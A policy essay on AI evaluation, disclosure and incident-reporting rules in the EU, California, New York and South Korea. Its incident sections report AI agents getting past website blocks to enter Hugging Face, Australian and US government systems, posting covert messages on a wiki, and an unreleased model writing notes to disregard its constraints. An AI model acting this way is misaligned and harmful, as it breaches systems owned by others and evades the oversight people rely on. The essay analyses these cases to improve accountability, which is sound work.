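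Pollution control provides good evidence on this problem. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. In a two-year experiment that the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues published in 2013, some factories instead had an auditor assigned at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less.

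A test of a model's intentions is harder to repeat than a measurement of smoke. But governments could fairly easily copy the method of payment, with developers paying into a common fund and someone other than the developers assigning the auditors.

Anthropic says that its evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. The evaluators it has named include Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps businesses adopt AI. Losing one contract would hurt a firm like that less than it would hurt a small laboratory, but the firm has other reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

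### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but has access to a company's staff and systems, ideally on much the same terms as an employee. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such access in September 2026, after the hacks, but have so far provided something rather different.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the six METR staff it has admitted to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The METR staff have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can require redactions in categories defined in advance, such as customers' data, legal advice and model architecture,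 and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. An examiner works for an authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour, whereas METR can only publish its views, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. They will look at training, tests and internal use, and at whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Transluce's team has six weeks to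 judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

These projects are worthwhile, but they give outsiders less access than employees have. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule could easily discourage the employees who have the most to say from contacting Apollo.

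OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its work, which helps readers tell whether a favourable result came from a broad assessment or a narrow one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do any of this, but concluded that OpenAI had not met Sam Altman's pledge.

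### What the redactions cost

METR's study of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic shows the value and limits of inside access. Over 11 weeks between August and October, a small team reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

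Outsiders can do little to narrow that range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this study, a much broader right than the one it described for METR's embedded staff. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers move faster.

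Liam Byrne's parliamentary committee asked for the missing material, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), who heads its UK and Ireland business, wrote that the information was commercially sensitive and conceded that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic has some reason for secrecy, since publishing a method for faster AI research could make the race worse. But that is a much stronger reason to keep the method from competitors than to withhold everything from a committee of MPs, who could have read the evidence in confidence.

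METR's right to describe what was missing was valuable here because readers might otherwise have assumed that they had seen the main evidence. The public still has to trust METR, though this is better than having to trust Anthropic. METR takes no fee for its risk assessments, but it depends on companies for the access and free use of models that the work requires.

An evaluator that needs companies to invite it back has a reason to be tactful, even if nobody pays it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on the understanding that they would approve what METR disclosed about them and could drop out without any announcement. METR acknowledged that its relationships with the companies had influenced its choices.

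### Legal powers of access

The EU can inspect a company without being invited, and its inspectors can demand more access than most embedded evaluators have received. But inspectors who arrive after an incident have to learn how the company works and whom to ask, which an evaluator who has spent months in the office already knows.

The best arrangement would combine independent evaluators with a public body that can act on their findings. A law could require the largest developers to admit evaluators approved by that body, and let it decide disputes over redactions. The evaluators would report anything dangerous to the body immediately, and it could order the company to act. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in decisions. At present, a company can release a model even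 after an evaluator has reported serious problems with it.

### What would show that outside checks work

METR's corrections show that an outside reader can find mistakes, but they do not show how often checked reports are more accurate than unchecked ones. Counting corrections would not settle this, because either a careless company or a pedantic evaluator could lead to a high count.

A randomised trial would give better evidence of whether outside checks make disclosures more accurate. Several developers could list the factual claims in their draft system cards, such as the share of dangerous requests a safeguard blocked, and an evaluator would check a random half before publication. A separate team, not knowing which claims had been checked, would then repeat the tests behind all the published claims. If the repeat tests confirmed 95 of 100 checked claims but only 80 of 100 unchecked ones,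 the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance and would justify spending a good deal on outside checks.

Researchers could also train a model to have a hidden fault and see which of three teams finds it. One team would get only the company's documents, another could question the model, and the third would have the access of an embedded evaluator. If the third team did no better than the second, companies would have a strong argument against letting outsiders into their offices. If only the third team found the fault, regulators should stop accepting the other two kinds of check as enough.

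Neither experiment would measure the pressure on an evaluator who wants to be invited back. A trial would have to vary who chooses and pays the evaluator to measure that, as the Gujarat trial did. The companies in the Joint Commitment are about to hire their first auditors, so the White House could still ask some of these companies to accept an auditor chosen at random.

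## Disclosure before release: training, internal use and incidents

Most disclosure rules take effect when a model goes on sale, but the best-known accidents of 2026 happened before then, while companies were testing models or using them for their own research.

The models that broke into Hugging Face in July included "an internal prototype" as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's electronic intelligence agency. OpenAI had not released the prototype, so no one could have learned about its risks from a system card. The Nightly's *Anthropic’s Claude AI model hacked three companies during safety testing* includes a less alarming case, in which an internal Anthropic model began attacking real systems during a test but stopped when it detected that they were real.

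Warning signs can appear even earlier, during training. In September OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased version of its Astra model had left notes telling itself to disregard its normal constraints and not to be subservient to people. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported that this happened 27 times. OpenAI's researchers found the notes in logs that outsiders cannot normally see.

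Unreleased models also write much of the code at leading laboratories, which can include the software that trains and monitors later models. A model that takes shortcuts in this work could damage its successor before anyone outside the company knows that either exists. This is more pressing now that Anthropic is, by METR's estimate, improving its models at about twice its previous pace. At that speed, three months of internal use covers as much progress as six months used to, so the public is further behind when the system card appears.

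### What developers owe before release

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. Summaries are due every three months unless the company tells the office in writing that it has chosen "another reasonable schedule." The requirement covers only these assessments, so a company could send every summary on time and never mention that a model had accessed someone else's database without permission. The company also doesn't have to tell the state when it finishes training a new model.

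Signatories to the EU code have more to do before a launch. The table combines the AI Act's notification rule with the code's safety chapter, drafted by Samwald and colleagues:

| Stage | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| The model reaches the compute threshold, or the developer learns that it will | Notify the Commission within two weeks |
| Within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before launch | Finalise its safety framework, then give it to the AI Office within five business days |
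| Throughout development | Run lighter tests at points it has chosen, such as a given amount of training compute |
| Before launch | Complete a full risk assessment |
| By launch | Give the AI Office a model report, or an interim version |
| After launch | Update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions |

The AI Office can therefore learn early that a model exists, but it doesn't receive the model report until launch unless it asks for information sooner. If a developer kept its best model for its own researchers, no launch would trigger a report. The code partly makes up for this by requiring the report on each released model to describe, in general terms, how more advanced models may differ and what new safeguards the company plans for them.

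The Paris Declaration mentions "training and internal use" only in the developers' promise to build ways of shutting down their models. That promise doesn't oblige them to report a shutdown. AISI has also turned its attention to the development stage, but its proposals are voluntary.

### When an incident becomes reportable

Incident reports are the main way officials could hear about an unreleased model between scheduled filings. The four sets of rules differ a good deal:

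| Rules | What counts | Who must be told | Deadline | Does a near miss count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches; deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | Not by itself |
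| California | Tampering with or theft of weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger | Only in the deception category |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours for most incidents | Much the same as California |
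| South Korea | Safety incidents, which the developer needs a system to monitor and handle | Ministry of Science and ICT, which receives the results of this work | None in Article 32 for a single incident | Article 32 does not specify |

The EU's fixed deadlines come from the voluntary code. The AI Act itself only requires a report "without undue delay", so Meta, which refused to sign the code, has no set number of days. Signatories must update their first report at least every four weeks until they have dealt with the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that. California's SB 53 lets developers amend their first report but doesn't require them to. It also lets members of the public report incidents, so Hugging Face could itself have told the state about the attack. However, officials have to review only the reports that developers send.

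The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Signatories must take near misses into account when they assess risks, and a near miss can oblige a company to update its model report, which then goes to the AI Office. Officials might learn of a near miss from the updated report, but probably much later than they would learn of an accident. California's deception category, by contrast, does not require anyone to be hurt.

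Some misbehaviour fits none of these categories. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, using it as a message board. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the case was neither clearly a security breach nor a serious harm, so the EU code did not obviously cover it. The incident was still useful evidence, because the agents' behaviour closely resembled what happened at Hugging Face.

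The EU's threshold is also unclear for conventional security incidents. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm to people, property, the environment, critical infrastructure and fundamental rights, but does not name cybersecurity breaches. The code does name them, but under its glossary the Act's definitions take priority. The Commission published a reporting template for the most capable models in November 2025, according to MLex (2025). But the Commission's draft guidance on what makes an incident serious applies only to "high-risk" AI systems, which are covered by a separate part of the Act, as the law firm Freshfields explains.

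OpenAI's reporting has been uneven. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes one report that the Act may not have required. In another case, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report, though it was in contact with the AI Office (Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Companies that want to comply could reasonably be confused about what to report, and others could exploit that confusion.

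### A slow developer gets more time

The EU's reporting deadline runs from when a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, and California's from when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI didn't notice the attack on Hugging Face for a week, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Hugging Face reported the breach about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*.

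A company with poor monitoring can therefore report late and still meet its deadline. The EU code limits this a little, because signatories must report on reasonable suspicion and must also look for incidents in sources such as press reports and research papers. A deadline that ran from when a competent developer should have noticed an incident would be stricter. It would also cause arguments about what competent monitoring involves, so regulators would first have to set minimum standards.

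### Agents on government websites

The clearest case of late reporting concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's researchers had an internal model search for information on public spending on medicines. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), a government statistics website repeatedly blocked the model, which then found a way around the blocks. It opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

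Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed this in New York on 23 September. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, said the files contained aggregated statistics and no individual medical data. He called the impact "relatively minor" but the delay in reporting the breach utterly unacceptable (Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026)).

Hall reports in *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* that OpenAI said it became aware of the breach in August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a public mailbox. The agency that runs the website took another five days to alert the national cyber security centre, and Albanese heard the following weekend. The government caused some of the delay, although a warning sent to a general inbox was likely to be passed on slowly.

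Albanese set up a taskforce to review the incident and asked for urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. He also said the case would inform Australia's planned AI standards law. If that law includes a duty to report incidents, it will go further than the data centre rules Australia has described so far.

Researchers found similar behaviour in North America. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, concluded that an agent had tried and failed to break into the US Department of Education's civil rights data website. АПН's *ИИ-агенты взломали не только австралийские, но и американские правительственные сайты* (2026), a Russian summary of other reports, says that agents also took information from the Census Bureau's site using login details found online, and posted public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission on a forum. *AI Agents Tried to Hack US and Canadian Government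 Sites* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports failed attempts against Canadian government websites too.

In most of these cases, the agents seem to have been looking for obscure data and kept trying after being refused. No one has reported an injury or large financial losses, so rules that depend on the amount of harm would miss nearly all of these cases. But a government would want to know if a company's software had been trying to get into its systems.

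### The Medicare case under each set of rules

If OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach in August, its deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code would have fallen between 6 August and 5 September, before the email to Australia on 10 September. The code gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report such a breach to the AI Office in Brussels.

OpenAI could have argued that it didn't have to file because the breach wasn't serious, since the agent opened only statistics. It could also have pointed out that the victim was outside the EU and that the model was internal. Lawyers already dispute whether the AI Act covers research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission could fairly have replied that the code's list of incidents doesn't depend on where the victim is, and that the code covers a model's whole lifecycle. Without clearer guidance,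 it would have been harder for the Commission to show that the breach was serious.

California would almost certainly not have required a report. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below the $1 billion that SB 53 treats as catastrophic. The deception category covers a model that deceives its own developer, not one that gets past a website's blocks. If the case had qualified, OpenAI would have had 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services, so the deadline would have fallen between 16 August and 15 September.

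New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a much quicker report, but its law was not yet in force and defines an incident similarly to California's. South Korea's ministry had said in January that no existing model met its criteria, and even for a covered model, Article 32 sets no deadline for reporting an individual incident.

The EU code is therefore the only one of the four that arguably required OpenAI to report the case. Even then, Australia would have depended on someone in Brussels to pass on the news. Neither the code nor SB 53 requires a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its model has entered, although that organisation has the most urgent need to know. Other laws, such as those on data protection, may require developers to do so in some cases.

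### The case for earlier reports

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, is the most detailed voluntary alternative. Alongside it, OpenAI released six reports that no law required, two of them about notes that models had written to themselves during training. OpenAI also admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as Forlini reported.

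But OpenAI still decides which cases to disclose, and outsiders sometimes report them first, as Reuters did with the German wiki. The problem is probably not limited to OpenAI. AISI disclosed a breach in which an agent used fake identities, but did not say whose agent it was. AAP reported that a researcher at the non-profit CivAI said the agent appeared to be Anthropic's, and that Anthropic said it was working with AISI to get more details. A legal duty to disclose would at least make it riskier for a company to wait and see whether anyone noticed.

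Early reports could leak. Plans for an unreleased model are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and a government office that collects descriptions of such models' weaknesses will attract spies. This risk is hard to dismiss after an agent got into a government server. Still, the EU code mainly requires the first report to include the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response, and little of this would help a competitor. The chain of events could help an attacker until someone fixes the flaw, so few people should have access to it. SB 53 already limits access to internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know.

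False alarms are a bigger problem. Models routinely behave strangely in training, and a rule that required companies to disclose every note about such behavior would overwhelm the AI Office's small evaluation unit. Most of the notes would probably describe harmless behavior. Journalists might also treat each one as a near miss, and companies would then write less candidly.

Reporting rules would be better if they separated model behaviour that stays inside the company from behaviour that affects someone else. If a model enters an outside system without permission, its developer should report it to the regulator and the system's owner within a few days, even if no one was harmed. Unauthorised access is usually easier to establish than catastrophic risk. Misbehaviour inside the company could go into a regular summary that gives the number of cases, a few examples and what staff did about them.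 SB 53's quarterly filings would be a natural place for this summary if the legislature extended them beyond catastrophic risk.

A weakness of this division is that regulators could wait three months to hear about the most worrying behaviour, such as a model sabotaging the code of its successor, because it might happen entirely on the company's own machines. Regulators would need a short list of internal events that also require a quick report, for example a model disabling its own monitoring.

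Researchers have reason to fear the burden too. Laboratories provoke bad behaviour to learn how to prevent it, and if they had to report to the government each time they succeeded, some would run fewer of these tests or keep fewer logs. SB 53's exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception protects this work. The mistake in the Hugging Face case was to let an exception for controlled tests cover a model that had already left the test environment. An exception limited to that environment would let researchers provoke their models freely while requiring them to report any that escaped.

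## Whether allies can agree on one standard

A developer whose model breaks into a foreign government's website may owe Brussels a report within five days and owe Sacramento nothing. A common standard would remove such differences, but governments and companies use the phrase for several things, some much harder to achieve than others:

| Meaning of "common standard" | What exists | What is missing |
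|---|---|---|
| The same test methods | Guidance from a network of national AI institutes | Guidance on testing agents and safeguards |
| The same reporting form | An OECD form about organisations and an EU form about models | A form for one model's test results that several governments use |
| Acceptance of another government's filing | A clause in California's law on federal incident rules | Any such arrangement between countries |
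| Identical law | New York's near-copy of California's law | Anything similar between countries |

### Shared test methods

Allies have made the most progress on test methods, and the United States is taking part. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and dropped "safety" from the name after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, when Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

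In February 2026 the members published eight principles, listed in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*:

- Evaluators decide what a test is for before they run it.
- They describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test.
- They choose settings that suit the question, which may be about a model's best performance or its ordinary use.
- They check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts.
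- They report each evaluation separately.
- They make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
- They estimate the uncertainty in their results and make tests resemble real use.
- They consider different languages and cultures.

Few developers would object to any of these principles, but following them would improve many system cards. For example, a company that published a refusal rate without explaining how its testers had phrased the requests would break the second principle.

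The members did not agree on how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be, or on which findings evaluators should share. Canada's institute has since argued for maximum transparency, with exceptions for details such as weapons-related datasets and ways to bypass safeguards, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The network completed its first detailed guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), in July. It covers only automated evaluations, in which software (often another language model) grades the answers. It leaves out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do something harmful. These tests matter most for incidents like the Hugging Face hack and for biological weapons. The guidance also does not cover how to interpret results,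 so two governments could follow it exactly, get the same score and disagree about whether the model was dangerous.

Two institutes could get different scores for the same model just because one found better prompts. Under the guidance, evaluators should grade every model's answers the same way but may prompt models differently, because a badly chosen prompt reveals little about what a model can do.

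Joint tests are a good way to find such differences. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first one in 2024, on Meta's Llama 3.1. A larger group tested agents in 2025, mainly to learn about methods rather than to rate the models. The network plans to pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

### Technical standards bodies

The main international standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, and organisations can be certified as meeting it. Its companion, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on assessing an AI system's impact. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that neither was designed to cover everything the EU requires from developers of general-purpose models, such as technical documentation and adversarial testing. The same is true of prEN 18286, a draft European standard on quality management. Certification therefore shows that a company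 has certain procedures, but not how dangerous its newest model is.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request for AI Act standards in May 2023. By November 2025, their joint committee had published 15 standards and had 25 projects under way, according to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025). The paper also found that the committee's work on robustness largely left out general-purpose models. The EU's code of practice has filled much of that gap for frontier developers.

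The Commission also allowed international standards to be used only if they fit the AI Act's aims, including the protection of fundamental rights. An ISO standard that dealt only with weapons and cyberattacks would need a European supplement.

*Position* (2026) proposes a shared technical layer beneath the different laws, including risk descriptions that computers in any country could read. A developer could then describe a model once, and each government could apply its own rules to the description. *Position* also warns that standards can entrench large companies and exclude small firms and firms from poorer countries.

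California could adopt parts of a good international standard without changing its law much. The state's *SB 53* (2025), reproduced by GovBuddy, already requires large developers to explain how they incorporate international standards into their safety plans. It also requires the state's Department of Technology to consider the thresholds in such standards when it reviews the law's definitions.

### Accepting another government's filing

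SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then tell the office that it will follow the federal rules instead, even if those rules don't require reports to California. A developer that does this and breaks the federal rules also breaks SB 53. This is a good design because it avoids duplicate paperwork and the state can still sue.

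However, the clause covers incident reports but not safety plans or reports on models, and a filing with a foreign regulator never counts. California also has little to designate. The Joint Commitment doesn't require incident reports. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so California could hardly treat it as equivalent to its own public law.

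The chemical industry offers a better example of how countries can accept each other's safety data. Under an OECD system that dates from 1981, governments accept data on a chemical from a laboratory in another participating country if the laboratory used agreed test methods and national inspectors monitor it. Agreed methods for frontier AI are only beginning to emerge, and there is no comparable system for inspecting evaluators. Governments will probably need both before they accept each other's model reports. They could accept each other's incident reports sooner, because these consist mostly of dates and facts.

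### Identical law

Outside the United States, most allies don't have a frontier AI law to harmonise. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses and incident reporting as they stood on 30 July 2026. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. (South Korea requires a risk assessment, which is a looser duty.)

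Agreement is easier in one way for governments without a statute, because they can copy a good one and have nothing to repeal. New York did roughly that with California's law. But governments could still apply the same text differently. Californian officials decided that the Hugging Face hack was not reportable, and officials elsewhere could decide under the same wording that it was.

### One model under four sets of rules

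Suppose an American developer had revenue of $2 billion last year and is about to train its first frontier model. The training run will use 1.06 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just above the Californian and South Korean thresholds. The developer has signed the EU code, plans to sell the model in California, South Korea and the EU, and has no office in South Korea. It settles its training plan on 4 January 2027, starts training on 1 February and releases the model on 1 June.

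| Latest date | Place | What the developer provides | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 January | Brussels | Notice that the model will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP | The Commission |
| 1 February, arguably | Sacramento | Safety plan | The public |
| 22 February | Brussels | Full safety framework | AI Office |
| Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Sacramento | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services |
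| 1 June | Brussels | Model report, or an interim version with the full one by 22 June | AI Office |
| 1 June | Brussels | Summary of training data | The public |
| 1 June | Sacramento | Documentation of training data, under a separate state law | The public |
| 1 June | Sacramento | Report on the model, including summaries of risk assessments and their results | The public |
| 1 December, with some exceptions | Brussels | Updated model report | AI Office |
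| On request | Brussels | Technical documentation, including training compute | AI Office |
| No fixed date in this example | Seoul | A local representative and, if the model qualifies, the results of its safety work | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| None, but yearly updates after the first report | OECD | Answers about the organisation | The public |

The February date for California is debatable. SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer once it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10²⁶ FLOP, and gives it no grace period to publish a plan. The company could argue that its model isn't a "frontier model" until it actually passes that threshold, which would be near the end of training. It could also let AISI test the model before June without triggering California's report, because SB 53 does not count sharing a model mainly for evaluation as deploying it. The duty to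 post documentation of training data comes from an older California law, according to the legislative summary that GovBuddy reproduces.

South Korea's requirements are the least predictable. The developer earns enough to need a local representative, but it may not have to file safety results, because the ministry could decide that the model doesn't meet one of the conditions other than compute. The developer might never file the OECD report either, since that is voluntary.

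### What the developer could reuse

| Content | Where it could reuse the content | Where the demands differ |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Brussels, Sacramento and many OECD answers | The EU code requires risk tiers and forecasts |
| Risk assessment and test results | Full version for Brussels, summary for Sacramento, basis for any filing in Seoul | The EU also covers manipulation and fundamental rights |
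| Training compute | Brussels, and to show whether the other laws apply | Governments count synthetic data differently |
| Incident facts | Brussels, Sacramento and possibly Seoul | Definitions and deadlines differ |
| Description of training data | Brussels and Sacramento | The EU requires the AI Office's template |

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) calls conflict between jurisdictions the biggest challenge to making rules work together. For this developer, the conflict is mild, because it could write the longest version for Brussels and shorten it for everyone else without breaking one law to obey another. The extra work is small compared with the cost of training the model.

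The sharpest difference is over whether companies must make their risk results public. The EU code often lets a company share them only with the AI Office, but California requires it to publish a summary. People in other countries can read that summary online, so California's rule effectively gives them the same disclosure.

Incident reporting is the best candidate for a common rule. After each incident, the company's lawyers have to check several definitions of a reportable incident within days, and a wrong answer could leave a government unaware of an attack. A single definition would save more effort than a single safety plan would, and be more useful to governments.

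### American plans and American models

At a June 2026 summit of Pax Silica, an American-led technology partnership, the Trump administration's Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg rejected a global governance framework and said governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, wrote that even President Xi's position differs from President Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is".

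The White House is less isolated when it asks allies to protect technology. In November, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom joined it in signing the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Japan and Britain had signed the Paris Declaration a week earlier, so they evidently don't think they have to choose between the two. The declarations' aims could still conflict if governments start treating details of a model's design or tests as technology to protect.

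Allies also depend on American models. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) notes that Anthropic had offered its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before Washington's export controls cut off all foreign access in June. Nothing suggests that an ally's disclosure rules prompted the order, but a government that relies on such a model to defend its hospitals from hackers now has a reason to avoid annoying Washington.

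The strength of that reason depends on what Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap or open alternatives. An ally can risk being strict if the gap is small, but Washington gains leverage if it grows. Winter-Levy recommends that governments look for leverage of their own in the supply chain. For example, the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI systems need. However, neither country is likely to stop exports over reporting requirements.

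### Which risks count

Allies also disagree about what developers should report on. The EU includes threats to fundamental rights, which SB 53 leaves out, and the American classified benchmark measures only hacking. Schwab and colleagues add that many governments care more about getting a fair share of AI's benefits, through computing power, skills and models that work in local languages.

A smaller common standard looks achievable. The Paris signatories agreed that their common framework should focus on misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from models acting on their own, including loss of control. Both the EU code and SB 53 already cover nearly all of these risks. Allies could all require reports on them, and each country could add other subjects.

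### Moving without Washington

Allies don't need American permission to set conditions for selling a model in their own markets. American developers have at least answered the EU's questions when a fine could follow. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can preserve meaningful control over their technology. A standard shared by several governments is also harder to abolish than Biden's reporting rule, which rested on a single executive order and ended when that order was revoked.

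There is also a commercial argument. Schwab and colleagues cite Iradukunda's view that the EU code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would cost too much. Companies that signed the code would then follow it worldwide, regardless of the US government's position.

Christoph argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork. It could give European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum, at little extra cost. This is a serious problem for a transparency standard, because its purpose is to make companies provide that documentation.

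Christoph's argument is much stronger for confidential filings than for public ones. A developer can easily send a long report to Brussels and nothing to Ottawa, but it can't easily publish a safety summary that only Europeans can read. Allies that want to act without Washington should therefore start with public summaries and agree separately to share warnings about incidents.

The analyst Anton Leicht is more pessimistic. According to Schwab and colleagues, he thinks that the AI Act has faltered, that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that no international instrument can bind a US government determined to control AI development at home. He thinks middle powers should concentrate on how people and businesses use models. He is right that middle powers have limited power. The White House has already persuaded companies to withhold models from AISI for 17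 days, and an allied standard would not stop it from doing so again.

Such a standard could still have a significant effect, even though it could not slow an American training run or reveal what American agencies had found in classified tests. The governments of Canada or Japan could learn which risks a developer had found in a model their hospitals use, and could decide not to buy it. A disclosure rule also requires much less of companies than a licence would, so Washington has less reason to retaliate.

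### Why developers want compatible rules

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls for compatible safety frameworks, trusted channels for sharing findings about risks, and co-ordinated responses to incidents. It argues that good evidence should be reusable. If evaluators disclosed which system they tested, which tools it had, how they brought out its abilities and how they checked the results, another government could rely on their work instead of repeating it.

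OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, hosted by the Linux Foundation, to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can apply. OpenAI also supports a lasting American framework and stronger national institutes that recognise one another's evidence. This is close to what the network's members want, and it would help small countries that cannot test models themselves.

OpenAI also has an obvious interest in helping to write the criteria that others will use to judge it. Rules can be compatible and still weak, and the easiest way to align EU rules with those of the United States would be to drop whatever the US government dislikes. Governments should therefore accept the offer of reusable evidence, but decide for themselves which tests are compulsory and who qualifies as an assessor.

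### The decisions to watch

AISI's proposed standards are due before the G20 meets in Miami this month. If they define a reportable incident, and the EU, Britain and California all adopt that definition, a developer could send all three the same first report. Britain will present its Manchester Compact to G20 leaders in November 2027, and their response may show whether the United States and China would accept that definition.

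The Paris signatories still have to choose a standard format for their findings, and a published template in 2027 would be a good sign. The network's guidance on agents also matters because a shared format is of limited use if every institute tests agents differently.

The new US Congress could pass a federal law on incident reporting. If the law was as strict as SB 53 and left state laws in place, California could designate it as a substitute for the state's own reporting rules, and developers would file one American report instead of two. Other governments would then have a federal counterpart to negotiate with. If Congress simply overrode state laws, allies would lose the published summaries that many of them now rely on.

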